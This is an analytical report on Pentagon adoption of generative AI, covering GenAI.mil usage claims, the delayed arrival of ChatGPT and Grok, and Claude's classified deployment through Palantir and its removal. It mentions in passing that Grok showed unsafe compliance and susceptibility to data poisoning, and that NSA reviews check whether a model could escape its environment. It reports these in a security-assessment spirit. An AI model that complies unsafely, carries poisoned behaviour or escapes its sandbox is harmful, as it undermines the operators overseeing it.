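Michael's starting figure is also doubtful. He said the department had only 80,000 AI users in December, which made the growth look nearly twentyfold, but 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT alone. Both numbers can be right if 80,000 counts people who were active at a particular time, but then it shouldn't be compared with a cumulative 1.5 million. It is fairer to compare cumulative totals: NIPRGPT reached 700,000 people in about 18 months, and GenAI.mil reached 1.1 million in two months. That is still very fast, though GenAI.mil had the advantage of an order from the defence secretary. GenAI.mil also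 included Gemini from the first day, so The Next Web was wrong to date the surge to Gemini's later addition.

Growth then slowed. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, and the Pentagon still gave the total as 1.7 million on 31 August, the day ChatGPT and Grok arrived.

In late September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's count of people active within a single week, which is much better evidence of habitual use than a running total. The count exceeds the running total from three weeks earlier by at least 300,000. Either the new models drew in many newcomers while most earlier users came back in the same week, or the Pentagon had changed how it counted. At about the same time, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*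 (Harper, 2026) reported on the most committed group. "Power user" has no standard definition, but the figure suggests that about a quarter of the people who used the portal that week relied on it heavily. These September figures don't show how many people used Gemini regularly in February, when it was the only model on the portal and had been available there for two months.

### Awards packages, procedures and reports to Congress

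Most of the documented use was for paperwork. In the first ten days, users told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues had used Gemini for awards packages, e-mails, memos, performance reviews and written orders. Some had already used public chatbots for the same tasks. The portal let them include controlled unclassified information, and the advertising campaign made it much better known than the older military tools.

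An infantry corporal used it to write his company's standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions for routine tasks. He drafted an outline and told the model what to include and what the document had to achieve, and the model covered points he had not considered. His superiors praised the result, but he warned that the model made mistakes and that users had to check everything. A reservist who asked for 60-day training plans was less impressed because the plans, though usable, lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler.

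Opinions of the model itself varied as much. One senior Army official thought Gemini wrote more naturally than other models the military had supplied and called it one of the best so far, if not the best. A defence official who knew the older systems thought some of them, including CamoGPT and Ask Sage, were more secure and had more applications.

Senior officials made larger claims about saving time. Glassman said in April that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report to Congress and had come back a week later calling the report their best in five years. He did not say which report. In June Michael described loading all the papers for an annual report into the tool and getting a draft in five hours instead of 200. The CDAO claimed users had cut many tasks "from months to days".

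Nobody has published the data behind these claims. Michael's figure of 200 hours seems more like an illustration than a measurement, and Glassman's example depends on a team's opinion of its own work. The potential saving on such reports is also modest for an organisation of this size. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited by Fortune (2026). If each of the 1,400 took 200 hours and Gemini cut that to five, the department would save about 270,000 hours, or about a year's work for 150 people. Large savings would have to come from hundreds of thousands of staff each saving a little time on everyday writing, which is much harder to measure.

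Glassman conceded that he did not expect "cold, hard metrics" and compared the task to working out how much time people had saved by switching from typewriters to Microsoft Word. That is a fair point about productivity, but it does not apply to accuracy. The Pentagon could have experts mark a sample of Gemini's answers to questions about Pentagon regulations and publish the result. The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates, accuracy measures or internal assessment of quality. The computer scientist James Purtilo told ClearanceJobs (2025) in the week of the launch that failing to study the effects in detail would be a missed opportunity.

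The Next Web argued that mistakes in this kind of work carry little risk because a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic in a draft. That is true of a job description but less convincing for reports to Congress, which legislators rely on to oversee the military. Someone who has spent five hours on a report instead of 200 has read far less of the source material and is less able to notice the model's mistakes.

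Users could build agents from the spring of 2026, but the headline count may also overstate actual use. Glassman said that staff had created 100,000 agents in two weeks. By late May the portal had recorded about 870,000 agent sessions, fewer than nine for each of those 100,000. Many people evidently built an agent, tried it a few times and stopped using it.

In September, officials with access to the portal were still divided. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quoted one who refused to look at any staff work that had not been through an AI model at least once. Another, who paid for Claude at home, said it took 20 minutes there to do what took four hours on government systems. This official blamed the lack of an API, agents and any link to the e-mail inbox. The portal had for months offered a tool for building agents, so the official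 may have meant agents that can act in other programs. The comparison is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a frontier model can lose much of its value when it runs in a separate browser window, without access to the files and programs people work in.

### Leaks, errors and a waiting list for training

Critics first worried about where the data went. Several service members asked DefenseScoop who could see their questions and whether the companies would use them to train commercial models. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) noted that this concern had troubled Pentagon security officials since the early days of commercial chatbots.

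Tyler Saltsman, a former Army officer, was more concerned about what users would enter. He expected them to paste in planning details, internal e-mails and tactics to get better answers, even on a military site. Saltsman runs EdgeRunner AI, which sells AI systems to the military, so he could benefit commercially from doubts about a rival's product. But Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, made a similar point to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that once someone has put information into a system that should not hold it, nobody can simply "wipe it clean".

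The IL5 approval is only a partial safeguard, because it cannot stop users from typing in secret information or compiling unclassified items into something classified. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents by May 2026.

The best counterargument is that the realistic alternative was worse. Some troops had already been using public chatbots for official paperwork, and the military had no control over that data. An approved portal gave those troops a reason to stop.

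Accuracy was the other main concern, and the Pentagon and one of its own officials disagreed about whether grounding answers in Google Search improved it. The CDAO said in its launch announcement that this grounding "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", false statements that a model makes up. A defence official told DefenseScoop that drawing on web content by default was "catastrophic for accuracy". Both have a point, because a model that looks things up invents less but can repeat errors from the web pages it uses. For a document on weapons handling, an answer based on a plausible civilian page may be worse than no answer. Users could switch the web content off, but the official doubted that the average user would know the setting existed.

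At the launch, the CDAO had promised free training to everyone, and the site did have an online training page. But more than a week later, users said they had received no formal course or comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force did not feel forced to use the portal, despite Hegseth's order, and decided to wait until somebody told him which tasks it was for. Others wanted to know whether they could use it for a risk assessment at a rifle range or a weather analysis for a drone flight, and who would be responsible if a mistake hurt someone. In January, the Marine Corps said that users must verify the output and are accountable for whatever they produce with it.

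Michael's office did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions in December, and Google replied with a link to a document about how it selects web content. In early February, DefenseScoop still found the department "broadly unforthcoming" about real uses and how it was handling the concerns.

Michael gave a fuller reply in June, saying that there was "risk in everything" but that the policies were clear, guardrails were in place, and the same rules applied to an AI model as to a web browser, which staff could also misuse. The comparison works for misuse but not for the model's own errors, because a browser does not write confident text that its user then signs. Michael added that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was still a waiting list. That was about 3 percent of the 1.5 million users he had just cited. By July the CDAO had a GenAI.mil task force working directly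 with units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

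## ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil: agreed but not yet available

By 11 February 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements to put three frontier models on GenAI.mil, but users could access only Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT were under contract for the portal but did not become available until 31 August, although some reports in February described them as already available.

### How the models seemed to have arrived

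The agreement with xAI came first, on 22 December 2025. In *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, the Department of War promised that staff would "soon" be able to use Grok at IL5 and targeted "early 2026" for the first deployment. Staff would also get live information from X.

On 12 January, Hegseth made the promise more specific, saying at the Texas headquarters of Musk's SpaceX that Grok would "go live later this month", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Grok did not launch that month.

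On 9 February the War Department announced a partnership "to integrate ChatGPT into GenAI.mil". *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026) noted that officials had given no date.

Breaking Defense, by contrast, reported that the Pentagon had "added the controversial Grok" three days before Christmas and was now deploying ChatGPT, and it referred to "all three AIs on the site". But that day's announcement was of an agreement to add Grok.

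The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's statement mixed future and present tense. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company "will deploy" a custom ChatGPT, but then said that the system "runs in authorized government cloud infrastructure". It also described OpenAI as "joining the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil", when Google was the only lab with a working model there.

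Later statements show that the workforce did not yet have access to ChatGPT or Grok on GenAI.mil in February 2026, though a few testers may have had early access. On 27 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future", according to the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). In mid-June DefenseScoop (2026) still described both models as awaiting integration.

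### OpenAI's terms

The agreement covered only unclassified work. OpenAI told Jeans and Seetharaman that the agreement was specific to GenAI.mil and that any other use would require a new or modified one. As of 11 February, the deal therefore did not allow the Pentagon to put ChatGPT on SIPRNet. The two sides signed a separate agreement for classified networks on 27 February.

Jeans and Seetharaman also reported that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions on users, though some guardrails remained. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026), published the same day, reports that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause but offered the military the public version of ChatGPT, with its standard guardrails. OpenAI apparently gave up contractual restrictions but kept the technical ones built into the model. An officer who asked ChatGPT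 how much explosive it would take to bring down a bridge would not breach the agreement, but the model might still refuse to answer.

OpenAI called the product "a custom version", which seems to conflict with Albergotti's account. Both descriptions can be right if OpenAI mostly customised how the model was deployed. OpenAI said that data from GenAI.mil would stay in the government's environment and would not train its public or commercial models. That requires a separate installation, but not necessarily a model that behaves differently.

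The standard guardrails more likely than not survived the negotiation. The main evidence against this is the disputed contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, executed documents only, and none of those it received was marked as a draft, so its reporters had good reason to think the document was the signed contract. But OpenAI's statement that it rejected the wording fits what Albergotti had reported seven months earlier, before anyone outside knew of it.

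OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. Some of them favoured it because they did not want to leave the advantage to Grok, according to a person familiar with the discussions. In public, OpenAI described uses such as summarising policy documents, drafting procurement papers and producing compliance checklists, but the clause allowed much more. In August, officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). OpenAI added that ChatGPT was poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power. Neither statement adds a prohibition to the contract.

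### xAI's terms and the case against Grok

Much less is public about xAI's agreement. Jeans and Seetharaman called it "similar" to OpenAI's, and the Wall Street Journal confirmed that xAI had accepted use in all lawful scenarios. Albergotti reported that Google and xAI, unlike OpenAI, had also removed some restrictions from the models themselves, but he did not say which restrictions.

That detail matters more for Grok than for Gemini because a General Services Administration (GSA) team had already found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". That is, without extra filters, the model too often did what users asked when it should have refused.

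Other objections came from inside the national security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude. This discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The CDAO also declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration. People familiar with that decision told the *Journal* that the sources of Grok's training data were hard to trace and that xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). More recent tests suggested that Grok was unusually susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by adding manipulated material to its data.

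Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, resigned in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had sent memos about Grok up the chain of command.

The public objections were mostly about what Grok had produced. Around the turn of the year, it generated sexualised images of real people without their consent. Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026), published the day after Hegseth's speech, reported that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and that Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation. On 9 February, the day of the ChatGPT announcement, six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth to ask whether the Pentagon had reviewed these incidents or compared Grok with other models before choosing it (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). They also asked whether X, or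 SpaceX, which had just acquired xAI, would be able to see what military users typed.

Thirty organisations asked the White House budget office to suspend Grok throughout the federal government. In Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*, they argued that the model broke the administration's rules, which require federal AI systems to be accurate and neutral and require agencies to drop any system whose serious risks they cannot reduce. They were challenging the GSA's purchasing contract, so success would not necessarily have stopped the Pentagon from using Grok under its own agreement with xAI.

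The security objections seem stronger for a military portal. A supply clerk has little reason to generate images, and xAI had by then limited its image tools to paying customers, although the episode is some evidence of how carefully the company tests its products. Data poisoning is a more direct problem for a model that is supposed to draw on live posts from X, where anyone can post. However, the NSA's review was 15 months old by February 2026 and predated Grok 4, the model xAI had offered the government in July 2025, so some of its findings may have been out of date.

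Officials replied to the critics in general terms. Parnell called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies. The GSA said it had evaluated Grok through its usual internal process and would keep offering it to agencies. Some US officials had found Grok good at playing the adversary in war games. Musk and xAI did not respond to the *Journal*.

Hegseth had given a broader answer in January, when he redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" AI that the military uses securely and within the law. Critics said Grok failed on truthfulness and security too, so the new definition did not resolve their complaint. In a letter on 15 March, Senator Warren was still asking whether the Pentagon had tested Grok at all. She also pointed out that hundreds of thousands of supposedly private Grok conversations had appeared in Google searches in 2025 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren,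 2026).

### Seven months of work on an unclassified system

| Model | Agreement for GenAI.mil announced | Users could log in | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 9 December 2025 | 9 December 2025 | None |
| Grok | 22 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 8 months and 9 days |
| ChatGPT | 9 February 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 6 months and 22 days |

The table makes Gemini's rollout look somewhat faster than it was. Google signed its Pentagon contract in July 2025, so up to five months of preparation could have taken place before anyone announced a product. The Pentagon announced Grok and ChatGPT before they were ready, so the delay was public.

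Work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information began only in February, according to Nextgov. Civilian agencies had been using ChatGPT since at least January 2025, but the Pentagon would not put its sensitive data into a commercial service and wanted a separate environment.

A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". Engineers have to find enough computing power, track users and the security conditions that apply to each, assemble the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it. DISA builds the environment, and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could break in or the model could escape it, for instance by reaching systems it should not access. Grok therefore had to satisfy the NSA, which had already singled it out as a security concern.

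This also explains how OpenAI could truthfully write in February that ChatGPT ran in an authorised cloud. The cloud had been approved, but engineers had barely begun building the military's version of ChatGPT, which was under contract but almost certainly not yet authorised. Grok's status is less clear. In its December announcement, the Pentagon referred to "newly IL5-certified capabilities", so some part of xAI's service may have been approved by then, but any such approval did not give users access that winter.

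Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reported that Mohammed Husain, who leads OpenAI's delivery of cyber projects, told a conference on 16 June that ChatGPT would go live "extremely soon" and that he expected to announce it in early July. On 2 July Kelley was still describing new models as planned, and the launch came about eight weeks after Husain's date. He misjudged it even though he was working on the project, which was already four months in.

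There is no good evidence that the objections to Grok delayed it. ChatGPT had attracted far less criticism and arrived on the same day. The NSA may have needed more time with Grok, or the Pentagon may have preferred to launch the two together.

### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

Both products that opened on 31 August were for controlled unclassified information at IL5. The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a familiar version of the commercial product, with chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs. Custom GPTs are versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for one recurring task, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling in travel forms. Other features were to follow.

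Users started with 5.4 Terra, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra was due "soon". OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on Amazon's commercial cloud in early June, so military users were behind other customers on the first day.

Grok for Government appeared under the brand Starshield AI, following xAI's merger with SpaceX. It let users choose between faster answers and longer reasoning, and save "playbooks", reusable instructions that a team can share. The Department of War suggested using it for market research and supply-chain management. The department did not mention the live information from X that it had advertised in December, and it is unclear whether it dropped the feature or just left it out of the announcement.

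### What the delay meant for classified networks

In the same speech in which he promised Grok for January, Hegseth said the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. He also said he was "blowing up" barriers to faster deployment, in which he included testing and the authority to operate. A new team could waive any requirement not written into law. Waivers can remove paperwork but can't provide computing power or a secure environment, and Grok still took more than seven months from the day of the speech to reach the department's unclassified networks.

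A classified version would have to go through installation and approval again. If ChatGPT had taken as long to reach classified networks after the agreement of 27 February as it took to reach GenAI.mil, it would have arrived in mid-September. This estimate is rough because GenAI.mil had to serve 3 million people, whereas a classified system can open to a few hundred, and a lab can save time by using a partner's accredited cloud. The Pentagon also did not plan to finish one level before starting the next. It announced agreements for classified networks on 1 May, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, when neither ChatGPT nor Grok was yet on the unclassified portal.

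The agreements came quickly. OpenAI signed a deal for classified work 18 days after announcing its deal for unclassified work, and xAI had a classified deal by 23 February, while Parnell was still looking forward to Grok's arrival on GenAI.mil. In February 2026, military users could therefore infer very little from a new agreement about when they would be able to log in.

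## Claude on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon

In February 2026, while OpenAI and xAI were still negotiating terms for classified work, Anthropic's Claude had already been running on classified systems for more than a year. It reached those systems through Palantir's software. On 7 November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform (AIP), which connects language models to an organisation's own data.

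### Three suppliers and one customer

Anthropic supplied the trained model. Palantir supplied the user-facing software and the IL6 environment where everything ran. Amazon supplied both the cloud beneath that environment and SageMaker, a service that runs machine-learning models so that customers do not have to manage the servers.

Suppose an intelligence officer at a SIPRNet terminal wants a summary of 200 reports about a foreign port. The officer types the request into Palantir's software, which finds the reports and sends them to Claude with the request. Claude runs on Amazon's machines inside the same closed environment. Its answer appears in the Palantir window, and no data goes to Anthropic.

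The partnership meant Anthropic did not have to build its own accredited environment, because Palantir and Amazon were already among the few companies with IL6 accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* noted that companies that had mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage. Amazon had another reason to help because it was a major investor in Anthropic.

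The military was Palantir's customer, and Anthropic supplied Palantir. In a memo of 2 March 2026, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes, Emil Michael wrote of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". A prime contractor deals directly with the government and brings in other companies. Michael did not name the contractor in that passage, but Palantir is the obvious candidate. Anthropic did not have its own contract with the Pentagon until July 2025.

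The companies expected agencies to use Claude to process large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents and help officials decide quickly in urgent situations. As evidence that this would work, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that a large American insurer had used 78 AI agents, built with AIP and Claude, to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours. Underwriting is a fair comparison for staff work, because both involve reading many documents and applying rules to them, but it is a weaker guide to intelligence analysis, where some documents may be deliberately deceptive.

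### Claude Gov

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, through what the court called "Anthropic partner platforms". Anthropic announced the models on 5 June (SiliconANGLE, 2025), about three months after the Pentagon started using them. By contrast, the Pentagon announced ChatGPT and Grok for GenAI.mil more than six months before anyone could log in.

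Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* listed four improvements over the company's ordinary models. Claude Gov refused less often when users gave it classified material, better understood intelligence and defence documents, was more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and was better at interpreting cybersecurity data. Anthropic gave no figures for any of these improvements.

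The lower refusal rate probably mattered most in daily use. There is good reason to train a model for the public to be cautious with documents marked Secret, because a member of the public who pastes one in has probably obtained a leak. On SIPRNet, analysts work with such documents routinely and will soon stop using an assistant that refuses to handle them.

Claude Gov also had weaker external safeguards, since its monitor could only record risk scores, and looser terms of use, though these still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic said Claude Gov had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

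The evidence that Claude reached Top Secret networks is much weaker than the evidence for Secret ones. The IL6 environment of 2024 could hold information only up to Secret. In June 2025 Anthropic wrote that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed Claude Gov, which could refer to the importance of the agencies or to the secrecy of their networks. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) quotes an unnamed source as saying that the models could operate in Top Secret environments. That makes it likely that some Top Secret users had Claude, but the source did not say where anyone had installed it.

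The name "Claude Gov" does not prove classified work either. Anthropic said in June 2025 that only people who worked in classified environments could get access, but in August it and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to Congress, the courts and the executive branch.

### Which approval covered what

By the summer of 2025 Claude's military deployment rested on several security approvals, which reporters and officials could easily confuse.

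| Approval | Who or what held it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret facility clearance | Anthropic as a company | Support for classified projects |
| FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5, granted in June 2025 | Claude | Work with unclassified and controlled unclassified information |
| IL6 | Palantir's environment and Amazon's cloud | Hosting of information up to Secret |

Anthropic's facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, showed that the government trusted the company to handle secrets, but it did not put Claude on any network. The June 2025 approvals covered Claude itself, but only below the Secret level. Claude's access to SIPRNet depended on its partners' accreditation and on the authority to operate for each system that contained it.

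Claude already had approval for IL5 work when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil at that level in December 2025, so a lack of security approval probably did not keep it off the portal. The Pentagon and Anthropic had begun discussing a GenAI.mil deployment that autumn, but the talks stalled over the "any lawful use" clause. As a result, Anthropic had no model on the Pentagon's main unclassified portal in February 2026, although it had the most established classified deployment of any lab.

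The government granted the facility clearance while Anthropic's restrictions on military use were in force. The judge treated this as evidence that officials did not consider the restrictions a security risk at the time. Before 2 March 2026, nobody at the Pentagon had identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk.

### Anthropic's view from outside

The court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not observe or control Claude once a partner had installed it. The company's role in a military deployment was limited to delivering the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor.

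After US special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. The inquiry suggests that Anthropic had little or no access to the military's prompts.

The question alarmed the Pentagon. In his March memo, Michael complained that during active operations Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems". He later told the court that he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies the military with operational software. Anthropic denied meaning to signal disapproval of any particular operation. The judge found no evidence of whether the executive had doubted Claude's competence, the morality or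 legality of the use, or something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

By August 2026 the government had given up most of its technical case, conceding that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model (one whose inner workings cannot be readily inspected). It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic to deliver a future version without secretly altering it first.

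### Summaries, Maven and raids

Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, gave the clearest public account of ordinary use in March 2026, when she told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than like an agent that acts on its own. Claude had no connection to "effectors", the military's word for anything that has a physical effect, such as a weapon. It turned large amounts of unsorted information into readable text. The same article cited a Bloomberg report that Claude had become a preferred tool for some defence staff.

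Kahn had left the Pentagon, so this was informed opinion and not official confirmation. It fits what Anthropic said when announcing its July 2025 contract, that Claude's place in classified workflows let defence and intelligence organisations process and analyse complex data rapidly. Neither Kahn nor Anthropic gave the number of users, which may have been anything from a few hundred to many thousands.

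Claude's best-known deployment was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Maven brings intelligence from many sources into one program, which commanders and their staff use to follow events and plan operations, including strikes. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Claude was built into Maven. Michael confirmed this on the record in September 2026, when he included Maven among the systems that the Pentagon had moved off Anthropic's models.

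Claude's presence in Maven raised a question about human control over targeting, even though Claude was not linked to weapons. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told *Scientific American* that a human may approve every target and still depend on a machine to choose the candidates. He compared this with Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that have reportedly produced long target lists for officers to approve. Such a system would fall outside a narrow definition of an autonomous weapon because a person makes the final decision. How much of a safeguard that decision provides depends on how long the person spends on each target and whether they can check the evidence behind it.

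Asaro was speculating about what Claude does inside Palantir's software. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that language models have many "boring applications", and these probably made up most of the use. But routine uses are hard to separate from targeting. Summarising 50 reports on one man's movements is routine work for an analyst, and it may also be the first step towards a strike on him.

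The evidence that Claude contributed to actual operations varies in quality. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used it in the Maduro raid through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but the Pentagon did not publicly confirm this at the time. The closest thing to official confirmation was a memo signed by Michael, a senior official, about the use of Anthropic's technology in "warfighting systems" during active operations. Anthropic replied that it had no objection, which suggests that both sides understood that the use had happened. The judge did not name the operation, but the details match press accounts of the Venezuela raid so closely that it was very likely the same one. Claude's task in it is unknown. It may have helped plan the assault or only translated documents.

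In early March, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a CBS News report, based on unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude in operations against Iran after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. The ban gave the Pentagon six months to phase out the model, so continued use did not violate it.

On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, came close to confirming the report when he discussed replacing Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) described them as "currently being used in US military operations in Iran". Those words are the reporter's, not Stanley's, but the reporter would probably not have attached them to his remarks if he had disputed them. The military's public statement was vaguer. According to Fox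 News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the military acknowledged using "advanced AI tools", a phrase that could cover dozens of products, and said that humans made the final decisions.

As of 11 February 2026, Anthropic and several former officials and journalists had said that Claude was in use on classified networks. No official source had yet confirmed that it had supported a combat operation.

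### Six months to remove a model

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave "Agencies like the Department of War" six months. That extra time is some of the best evidence of how deeply the military had built Claude into its systems. Civilian agencies needed only days. The Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to take Claude off an internal website, officials at Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and Treasury staff had lost access to Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies could mostly just block access to an outside service, while the Pentagon had to remove Claude from other companies' products while its users were at war.

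On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its organisations to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also applied to defence contractors. On 17 March, Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, although work to install a different model was under way.

The source close to Palantir who called swapping models simple was probably right about the installation itself. AIP sits between the user and the model, so Palantir's engineers could in principle connect a new model without rebuilding everything users see. But staff had built their own workflows around Claude, and someone had to test each one with the replacement, because an instruction that produces a table from one model may produce three paragraphs from another.

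Users also had to unlearn habits. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to machines, and expected a somewhat higher risk of it during the changeover. Experienced users had learned by trial and error which of Claude's answers to double-check. With a new model, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss different ones. According to Scientific American, the heaviest users were the most exposed because they had customised the most.

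Claude had also spread through the defence industry. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defence start-ups, told CNBC that ten of its companies with Pentagon work had backed away from Claude for defence purposes and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Trade associations told the court in California that their members faced re-engineering what they sold to the government. The members did not know what the ban required for products containing work that Claude had helped produce. If an engineer had used Claude to write part of a logistics program, removing Claude from the engineer's laptop would leave that code in place. Some of these companies had used Claude as an office tool rather than as a component of a military system, so their number is only a loose measure of how much the armed forces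 relied on it.

The length of the removal is also an imperfect measure of how much staff relied on Claude, because even a lightly used model might have taken months to replace on classified networks. A replacement had to pass its own security reviews, and the Pentagon had signed its first classified agreements with OpenAI and xAI only in late February. Stronger evidence is that officials kept Claude running during operations against Iran after calling its maker a threat to national security. They would probably not have done so if staff could easily have managed without it.

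### Was the move completed?

On 10 September 2026, nine days after the original deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The deadline may no longer have been legally binding, because the court in California had suspended the ban in March, though it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

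Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured, which could have been systems, users, contracts or the amount of computing. If 90 percent of users had moved but half the systems had not, most of the engineering work would have remained.

His statement shows that the last tenth lay outside Palantir's systems. The Palantir deployment was the best known but not the slowest to replace, perhaps because one company controlled the software and could make the change for everyone at once. Claude was also in products from other contractors, each with its own engineers and approvals. Descriptions of Claude as available to the military only through Palantir were therefore too narrow, at least by the time it was removed.

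The best evidence that the Pentagon finished replacing Anthropic's AI is Sankar's statement to CBS in October that it had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar knew what ran in Palantir's software, but Michael had already said that this part was done. As a contractor, Sankar had less insight into other companies' systems, and he had a commercial interest in telling customers that the change had gone smoothly. The Pentagon probably met its target or came close, but an official statement that the last 10 percent had moved would be better evidence.

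Even if the department had stopped using Claude entirely, it might still have used other Anthropic technology. According to news reports from around April 2026 that the court cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. In August the government was still discussing with Anthropic how to use it. It is unclear whether the agency kept Mythos after September, when a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a second designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Palantir never broke with Anthropic, and in November Sankar said that his company still worked with Anthropic and that he did not regret the partnership, according to Constantin (2026), *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t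 regret working with Anthropic*.

### Reliance on one model

At the September roundtable with reporters that Vincent covered, Michael said that, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He said that if that model had been Gemini, or another that had not kept up with the frontier, the military would have been stuck with second-rate software while the lead among the labs changed every month.

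"Solely" is too strong for the whole department, since other language models had clearance for some classified systems. But it is credible as a description of what many users on those networks depended on, and it was an awkward admission from the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology. The danger he described was also milder than the one that materialised. The Pentagon had to replace Claude because it and Anthropic could not agree on terms, not because the model had fallen behind. On 24 February Hegseth had told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute. A second model already in place would have made the disagreement much less disruptive for the military.

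The Pentagon had created a similar dependence within its unclassified network. Gemini, which Michael himself had used as an example, was the only model GenAI.mil offered until the end of August 2026.

Michael said the change had "been great". He said troops on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either. Different models may well suit different missions, but his account is weak evidence of which was best. He had led the negotiations that ended in the break with Anthropic, he offered no measurements, and his users were comparing new versions of ChatGPT with a Claude model that had left Maven months earlier.

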